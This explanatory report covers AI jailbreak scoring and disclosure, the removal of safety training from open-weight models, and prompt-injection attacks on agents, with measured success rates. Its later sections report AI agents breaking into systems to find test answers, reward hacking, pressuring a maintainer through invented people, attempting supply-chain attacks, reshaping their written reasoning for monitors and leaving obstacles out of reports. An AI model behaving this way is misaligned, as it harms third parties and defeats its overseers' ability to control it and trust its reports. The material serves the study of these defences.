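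The Forum's framework uses scores from 0 to 3 and covers both how severe a jailbreak is and how likely attackers are to use it. Like Anthropic's draft, it measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. But it gives capability gain more influence, because that score sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating.

Suppose all four of Anthropic's axes ran from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A jailbreak that gave attackers very little might score 1 for gain and 4 on each of the other axes, for a total of 13. Another that greatly helped expert hackers but was narrow and hard to find might score 4 for gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of only 7. Anthropic's assessors could raise the second jailbreak's level, but they could not lower the first one's.

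A ceiling stops a jailbreak that adds little capability from being rated high just because it is easy and well known, and a floor stops one that adds a great deal from being rated low just because it is obscure. This seems an improvement, but it also makes the rating depend more on capability gain, which is probably the hardest axis to judge. The Forum invited comments on the framework until 21 December.

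### Who grades the jailbreak, and against what

Both frameworks come from the companies whose models they rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers have an incentive to understate a jailbreak's severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They welcome the CJS scale but want independent experts to hear appeals against developers' scores. They also want a company's leaders to approve any decision to overrule an expert and to count such decisions in published statistics.

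Resilient Cyber raises the same concern and suggests giving the work to an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for flaws in AI. The author is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake in the proposal. Giving the task to the government might not make it more open. Semafor's *View* reported in August that the White House had discussed its own framework for judging models' cyber risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details.

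Even honest assessors would have to measure a jailbreak against a baseline of what ordinary models can already provide. As those models improve, the jailbreak's score will fall even if the damage it could do stays the same. A low score then means only that fixing this jailbreak would not help much, and the attack could still be dangerous.

The comparison can also excuse every company at once. Suppose five companies sell models that will all help with the same dangerous task after a simple jailbreak. Each company could score its own jailbreak at zero because the other four models are just as easy to misuse, but attackers would lose the ability if all five companies fixed their models. The excuse is much stronger if an open-weight model can do the task, because no company can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Assessors should therefore ask whether the alternative will still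 be available after other developers have fixed their models.

Resilient Cyber adds that a jailbreak's severity depends on where the model is running. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a chatbot that answers customers' questions. CVSS base scores leave out similar context, such as whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

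This objection matters most to a company that wants to protect its own agents. Someone who deliberately misuses a model can supply the terminal, the harness and the hacking programs. A developer that sells access to a model therefore has to assume that a jailbreak will be used in the most dangerous of these set-ups.

### Where to report a jailbreak

A rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. Most researchers can't take their findings straight to the White House, as Amazon could. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

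In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a record that a company knew of a danger could help prove negligence.

The two companies that pay for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore not be free to warn the other companies. Publishing it on social media would warn everyone, but attackers could use it before the companies fixed it.

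After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure rather than the level of risk, because Anthropic's channel for biological and chemical weapons remains closed.

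They propose an independent clearing house that would take jailbreak reports year-round and grade them by one published standard. It would alert every affected company and the relevant authorities at the same time, then keep the details secret for a limited period while the companies fixed the problem. It would then help the researcher publish, and it would report how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each developer took to fix them. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so he knows the problem first-hand but also works in the field he wants to reform.

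The CERT Coordination Center, founded in 1988 as part of the Software Engineering Institute, receives reports of flaws in ordinary software and helps the affected companies agree on repairs and publication. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. The tool is still at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

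## Do freely downloadable models make guardrails pointless?

When the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could take the model offline for everyone. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, can't do that with Kimi K3 because it published the model's weights, or parameters, in late July 2026, and everyone who downloaded them now has a working copy.

The guardrails that remain on an open-weight model depend on who runs it. The table compares a developer's own service with a copy on someone's private machines.

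| Protection | On the developer's service | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The user has to get around it | It comes with the file, but the holder can remove it |
| Safety classifiers | They can scan every request and answer | They run only if the holder installs them |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can look for misuse and close accounts | Nobody is watching |
| Repairs after a jailbreak | They reach every user at once | The holder can keep the old version |
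| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Nobody can recall the file |

AISI stresses that a developer permanently loses these options, because people can copy the file and pass it on. Some users rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The host can add classifiers and close accounts, but a customer who dislikes its rules can move to another host.

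### How easily refusals come off

Removing refusal training is cheap. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics card and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. Removal gets harder as models grow, but most users never need to do it themselves, because volunteers publish altered copies on the same sites as the originals.

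The method also works on much newer models. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic altered GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The altered model refused less often and could still do most of its normal tasks.

A counter-terrorism organisation compared altered and unaltered models in a pilot test in July 2026. It asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each request came in three versions: one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose and one from a supposed researcher. The testers asked only once each time and used no jailbreaks.

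About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. The models refused 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised the share of requests the models helped with from 17 to 42 per cent. Two of the 27 models were altered copies with their safety training removed, which helped with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

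The test included only two altered models, and a model that answers everything may still get many answers wrong. The test also covered terrorism in general rather than hacking. Among the unaltered models, open weights did not always mean weak guardrails. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Claude as one of the two safest, but that ranking applies only to the version its developer published.

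In cybersecurity, several leading open-weight models hardly refuse even before anyone alters them. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the same test. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

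Kimi K3 is similar. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the version on Moonshot's own service before the weights came out. The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In August the security company Frontier Security also tested Kimi K3, and its chief executive, Yaron Singer, called it "a very good hacking model". Moonshot did not immediately comment, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Frontier had used free testing software from AISI, but an AISI representative said Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims, so the test by AISI and CAISI is the better evidence.

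### Can developers make safeguards stick?

Some researchers try to train models so that later retraining cannot easily undo the safeguards. They have reported good results, but Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to an attack could defeat defences that had seemed durable. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also try as often as they like, with no provider to notice the failed attempts.

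Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered relevant documents out of the training text, then tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, far more than earlier defences had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the request.

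That weakness matters more for an agent with a terminal, which can look up a known software flaw while it works. Filtering also works poorly against hacking because much of the skill is ordinary programming. A model that can follow a program through thousands of lines and see why it crashes has learned most of what it needs to find a security flaw in it. A filter strict enough to remove that skill would also make the model bad at programming, and few people would want to download it.

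*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of its model of the same name, says that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws, and Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". If the gains did come from later training, filtering the original training text more strictly might have made little difference. However, this is the company's own account, and it does not specify how much of the later training involved security work.

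### How far behind are open-weight models?

If nobody can keep guardrails on an open-weight model, the value of guardrails depends partly on how much more the best closed models can do. Researchers usually measure this gap in months, by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

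Two months later, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models that were four months older. In long simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

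The newest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which in October put the gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, by then the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. The gap has not necessarily grown since July, because the two organisations measure different things. Epoch AI combines about fifteen tests, most of which require a model to write code that exploits a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at this, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, so open-weight models had further to catch up.

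On one test of building cyberattacks, a freely downloadable model nearly matched a closed one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Kumari. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic ran the comparison, and because it sells closed models, it has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous.

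These figures compare what the models can do when safeguards don't limit them. When CAISI tested Kimi K3 against American closed models, for example, it used versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Few criminals can get those versions. For someone who cannot jailbreak the best closed models, an open-weight model may already be the strongest one available. Guardrails on the closed models then delay that person's access to the same capabilities by roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind.

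### Schneier's case for futility

Bruce Schneier argues in Foreign Policy that American companies' lead, if any remains, is only a few months and hardly worth defending. He says open models in good harnesses can equal the leading ones, and that Kimi K3 rivals its American competitors even without such help. He adds that nothing can stop anyone from using Kimi K3 for an attack.

He argues that most controls apply in one country while companies all over the world develop AI, and that most have no effect on models people run on their own machines. He therefore calls every attempt at control futile, including export controls on chips.

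Schneier's claim about Kimi K3 was too strong as applied to cyberattacks when he made it. TechInformed reports that the model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, released the month before, and GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Schneier's description of open-weight models has become more accurate since he wrote it.

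Schneier is also right that refusals, classifiers and account closures can't stop someone who runs a private copy, and neither can a kill switch that the person can remove. Export controls on chips instead aim to limit the computing power a developer has for training its next model, and the number of copies anyone can run. People can download Kimi K3, but that doesn't show whether export controls slow the development of its successor. The controls may fail too, but showing that would take evidence about chip supplies and training costs, which he doesn't offer.

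Developers outside the United States sometimes control releases too. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model for Z.ai during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is short, and a less cautious company could skip the wait. Still, Z.ai chose to delay a release that Schneier treats as beyond anyone's control.

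Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. That position makes sense only if partial control is worth having, which is the main point on which Schneier and his critics disagree. Although a lead of a few months would not keep an ability from attackers permanently, it could be very useful for repairing software before they get it.

### What a few months are worth

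In *The Defender's Window*, published while GLM-5.3's weights were still unreleased, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that defenders should use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before the model's release. OpenAI had begun giving its strongest cyber abilities only to trusted defenders, and Brockman expected the new open-weight model to make attacks considerably more dangerous.

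Brockman tried this on his personal website, which is simple and which he had expected to offer attackers few ways in. GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. He admits many of the problems were probably not exploitable on their own. He also recommends OpenAI's products throughout, although he mentions that competitors' tools would also work.

A delay helps more when defenders repair flaws quickly. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access repair half of the remaining flaws each month. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears immediately, attackers can use it to find all 1,000. If it appears after four months, about 63 flaws are left, and after seven months, about 8. If defenders repair only a twentieth of the remaining flaws each month, about 815 are left after four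 months.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, seems to have fixed bugs quickly. It had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both more capable models and its own improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms. The total doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used.

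A later experiment with Firefox tested what this head start had achieved. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 recent versions of the browser and the public record of later changes to its code. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can see a fix before most users receive it. The model identified which changes fixed security flaws and built attacks on versions that didn't yet have the fixes. Someone who opened a malicious web page in one of those versions could have had files stolen.

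The attacks worked on all six releases between 17 September and 26 October and cost roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian report on the study, adds that each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours. Every attack also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Either Mozilla's intensive search in the spring had missed the flaw, or the flaw had entered the code since.

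The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. The result shows that, for now, a well-protected product can withstand attacks using the best open-weight model, though a stronger model might succeed.

Early access therefore seems to help, but it doesn't protect users who haven't yet installed a repair. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. This secrecy helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the repair. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but much of the software in hospitals and factories does not, and its owners may still be running a flawed version years after the repair came out.

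### Expensive models and lazy attackers

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes only half a byte, the model needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres. Most people couldn't run it at home, but a state or a large criminal group could afford the hardware, and others could rent it.

Smaller models weaken this barrier. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, so by the same calculation the model itself would fit on two such chips. The developer who writes as jyn thinks nearly anyone with some savings could run it day and night. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. Kumari reports that this cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

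Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. However, these prices are for the developers' own services, where the developers can still monitor what customers do. An attacker who wants privacy has to pay for machines and set them up.

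That extra trouble may be why most attackers in Cisco Talos's logs used closed models, which seldom refused them for long anyway. But the attacker who targeted Telegram's users switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, and others may do the same as they hear about such options. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

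Attackers who switch to a weaker model may not lose much. OpenAI writes that criminal groups can do real harm with capable mid-tier systems. A weaker model is good enough to write phishing messages or search stolen files, so refusals by the best models will prevent little of that work if attackers are willing to switch.

Suppose a closed model's guardrails always hold. If s is the share of refused attackers who switch to an open-weight model, and r is the harm they then do as a fraction of what they would have done with the closed model, the guardrails prevent

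1 − s × r

of the harm. If 80 per cent switch and do 70 per cent as much harm, the guardrails prevent 44 per cent of it. If everyone switches and does 95 per cent as much, they prevent only 5 per cent. Guardrails become pointless only when both numbers are close to one, which is more likely for phishing than for an attack that needs the strongest model.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

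Nobody has measured well how many people give up after a refusal and how many move to another model. Investigators could count both with more logs from attackers' machines. If they found that nearly everyone who was refused soon got the same work done elsewhere, Schneier would be right about refusals, at least for that kind of work.

To estimate how much harm attackers could still do after switching to an open-weight model, testers could run one with its guardrails removed and the best closed model against the same network while staff defend it. If the closed model did much better, that would mean its guardrails keep attackers from capabilities they cannot easily get elsewhere.

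The value of delay is easier to test. Researchers could give GLM-5.3 two versions of the same program, one from before defenders had access to Mythos Preview and one from the day GLM-5.3's weights came out. If the model could exploit far fewer flaws in the later version, defenders used the time well. The test should cover hospital and factory software as well as browsers, in the versions organisations actually have installed. If only the browsers improved, the delay would have helped companies like Mozilla but left hospitals about as exposed as before.

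## Can guardrails stop harm that the user did not ask for?

An agent may do harm that its user never asked for, either because an outsider planted instructions in material the agent reads or because the agent goes beyond its task on its own.

### How a stranger can give an agent orders

Suppose the shop owner's agent opens the morning's order file, which contains an instruction from a stranger to send the customer list to an outside address. The harness adds the file's contents to the prompt, which already holds the system prompt and the owner's request. The model reads all of this as a single stream of text, so the stranger's instruction can look much like the owner's request.

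In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in data that the model retrieves. The harness can label where each piece of text came from, and developers train models to put the user's wishes ahead of anything in a file. But putting the user first is only a learned tendency, like refusing harmful requests. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that models sometimes struggle to tell a user's genuine instructions from these hidden commands. Having agents ignore every instruction in a file would not work, because users often want them to follow some, such as the steps for installing a program.

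Researchers at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg tested an ordinary type of company agent that could search both the web and internal documents. They found that one web page with hidden text could make the agent look up a secret in those documents and send it to an attacker, while the user saw only a routine search. The researchers tried 1,068 versions of the attack on each model, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* (2025). Some models consistently followed the instructions in the hidden text and others resisted nearly every attempt, but larger models were not reliably safer.

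Web pages containing instructions aimed at AI agents already exist. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month and found pranks, such as a request to "tweet like a bird", as well as attempts to steal data or delete files. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the malicious kind increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which published a similar study that week, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint considers an agent that can only summarise pages a low risk and one that can run terminal commands a high-impact target.

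Some of the real attacks work on at least some models. The security company Zscaler found a fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key from the attacker. Zscaler ran its own agent on 26 different models and sent it to the page. Four of the models made the payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

An attacker can also combine prompt injection with ordinary software flaws. In 2025, experts at CAISI did this to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the attack could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

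### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers' own figures are hard to compare. A VentureBeat comparison of safety documents from spring 2026 found that Anthropic tested four kinds of agent work and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for one kind of work, using known attacks, and Google published no figures for Gemini.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched an independent alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. The company writes the tests, runs them on new models and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it collects attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. In one competition on prompt injection, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to take over an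 agent without its user noticing. They succeeded against every model (Dziemian, 2026).

The tracker measures how often an attacker takes over an agent within 15 attacks. The best result was 2.3 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the worst was 94.3 per cent, for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica. Open-weight models generally did worse. For example, attackers took over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7 per cent of the time, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *AI 作弊率测试出炉*.

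These figures count an agent as failing if even one of 15 attacks succeeds, so the success rate of a single attack is lower. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, about 0.16 per cent of single attacks would succeed against the best model and about 17 per cent against the worst. Even a model that resists most attacks offers little protection if an attacker can plant as many pages as they like.

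Real attempts are not independent. In an earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. Persistence helped the attacker a great deal, but less than it would have with independent attempts, presumably because the model resisted some attacks however often the testers tried.

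Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It is developing 12 sets of tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still ranked last.

Newer models are much harder to hijack, and extra checks help further. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added probes that look for planted instructions and a classifier that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). With that number of scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, and real attackers will adapt to the new checks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt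 injection is not a problem one can solve and move on from.

### Agents that overstep their task

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 without anyone planting instructions for them to do so. IT之家 writes that they were looking for answers to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

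Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well without properly doing the task. Gray Swan's tracker measures this in 25 ordinary scenarios. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Google makes both the model that best resists prompt injection and the one that cheats most, so a developer's success with one problem does not reliably predict success with the other.

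AISI had its own incident later that July, while it was testing seven models on simulated networks. The models had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, and in ten of them an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also attempted prompt injection by planting hidden instructions for other AI systems to find.

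AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and its staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. The two Sol actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine runs, about a fifth of its 43. That fraction is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this again, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

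Mistakes in some of the test instructions were part of the cause, because they led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell exactly when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

To study the behaviour safely, AISI then built simulations in which no command reached a real system. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder plants malicious code in software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 was tested in fewer runs. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently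 if it notices that it is in a simulation.

Other cases have involved real targets. Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's tests, after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics website and opened non-public files. Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

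### What these tests left switched off

AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers in both its studies, and OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test without its usual safety filters. Testers do this to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous. The results therefore show what unguarded models may do, but not how often the guardrails on a commercial product fail.

If Astra's classifiers stopped 95 per cent of the supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations, the share of runs with a completed attack would fall from 29.2 to about 1.5 per cent. The 95 per cent is only an illustration, as nobody has published the real figure. That figure would apply only to AISI's scenarios, which drew on earlier incidents, and most people never give an agent a task like them.

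The studies are better evidence about alignment training. AISI writes that it was not previously clear that a model with such training needed to be told explicitly to leave strangers alone. Its results suggest that this training alone does not reliably keep an agent within its task, even when no one tries to jailbreak it.

A company can reduce the risk of unsanctioned attacks with very little effort by writing precise limits into its system prompt, but it cannot rely on the prompt alone. When AISI told Astra that anything not on a list was out of bounds, such attacks fell substantially but did not stop completely, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The model often recognised the limits in its reasoning before going beyond them.

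AISI found the newer model, Astra, worse than Sol, but OpenAI found the opposite in its own tests. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time in those tests and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, because training may have taught Astra to respect limits in the situations OpenAI tested but not in all others. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card warning that the lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

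Later models have not clearly improved. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

### What a filter can catch when the request is innocent

A classifier that reads only the shop owner's request will find nothing harmful, because the owner wants to repair a program that imports orders. A useful check has to examine what the agent reads or does.

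Checking what the agent reads can stop some prompt injections before the model acts on them. It can't prevent an agent from overstepping on its own initiative, because there are no planted instructions to detect.

Checking the agent's actions addresses both harm the user asked for and harm the user didn't, and an ordinary cyber classifier may already do part of this. Code that breaks into another company's server looks like an attack whether a criminal requested it or the agent wrote it unprompted. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it saw from Astra. Such safeguards protect least where users have permission to do offensive security work. For example, an agent running on Mythos 5 without cybersecurity restrictions could attack the wrong company during an authorised test.

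Many harmful actions don't look like attacks. Sending a file, paying a bill and deleting a folder are everyday tasks that are harmful only when the user didn't want them done. A classifier trained to recognise malicious software would probably allow all of them. A guardrail has to compare each action with what the user asked for, as Anthropic's review of risky actions is meant to do, but users' requests are often vague. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the old orders" may or may not want it to delete them.

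Such a check also has to be very accurate, because an agent may run hundreds of commands in one task. If it wrongly stopped one harmless command in a thousand, independently each time, a task with 300 harmless commands would have about a 26 per cent chance of being interrupted at least once. Checking only risky actions, such as payments and deletions, would cause fewer interruptions but miss harm that builds up through small steps.

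A monitor could also read the model's written reasoning, where Astra often wrote that it was about to exceed its limits. But OpenAI found in one test that Astra changed its written reasoning as instructed in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only commands and no written reasoning.

The simplest check is for the agent to ask permission before it attacks. In AISI's simulations, Astra often did this, while the two older models never did. A person could have refused these requests, but Astra received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

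## What can limit the damage when guardrails fail?

An attacker who gets past a model's guardrails still needs an account that stays open, enough time to finish before anyone notices, and a vulnerable target. Providers decide who gets an account and how closely to monitor it. Companies decide what their own AI agents can access, and hospitals and power stations decide how quickly to patch their software.

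The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) lists most of these protections and the limits of each, based on discussions among the industry body's members. It doesn't prescribe a particular combination, and it says many of the protections need more research to show how well they work. It also notes that members' risk thresholds mostly concern help for unskilled attackers. They generally leave out skilled, well-funded groups, which could do the most harm.

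### Who gets access

Trusted access, which gives verified users a less restricted model, makes strict guardrails on ordinary accounts easier to justify. If a hospital's security tester can apply for trusted access, the provider can refuse more requests from unverified users, although a criminal can still open an ordinary account.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Its wider Daybreak programme now has two tiers, Blue for general defence and Red for authorised security research with more advanced models, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca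 por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026).

Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan to reach more defenders with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which admits only selected partners. Both companies verify identities, monitor use and can withdraw access.

How much these programmes keep from attackers depends on how the restricted model differs from the public one. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, so someone with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards would get much the same abilities without applying to Glasswing. In June, OpenAI reported that its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws, while the public GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent.

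The gap may be wider for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offered first to a limited number of Red customers in November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. The comparison comes from OpenAI's own tests, but if it holds, an attacker who jailbreaks Astra would still lack some of GPT-6 Cyber's abilities.

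The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that applicants can fabricate credentials, that people change employers and that legitimate organisations sometimes employ criminals. Thieves can also take over an approved account. If each account had an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, a programme with 50 accounts would have about a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one, and a programme with 5,000 would lose an average of 50. A larger programme helps more defenders but gives thieves more accounts to target. OpenAI has tightened its identity and account security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

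But a small programme leaves out most of the organisations that need help. The Forum notes that strict vetting can exclude smaller organisations that lack the staff to get through it. Hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't run a specialised security model themselves. OpenAI plans to reach them partly through companies that manage security for many clients, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Those companies would then have more of the responsibility for oversight, and an attacker who breaks into one may be able to reach all its clients.

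Cost is another barrier. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* promises $1 billion of subsidised access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States. The subsidy covers the use of OpenAI's products, so it doesn't pay for staff or new equipment.

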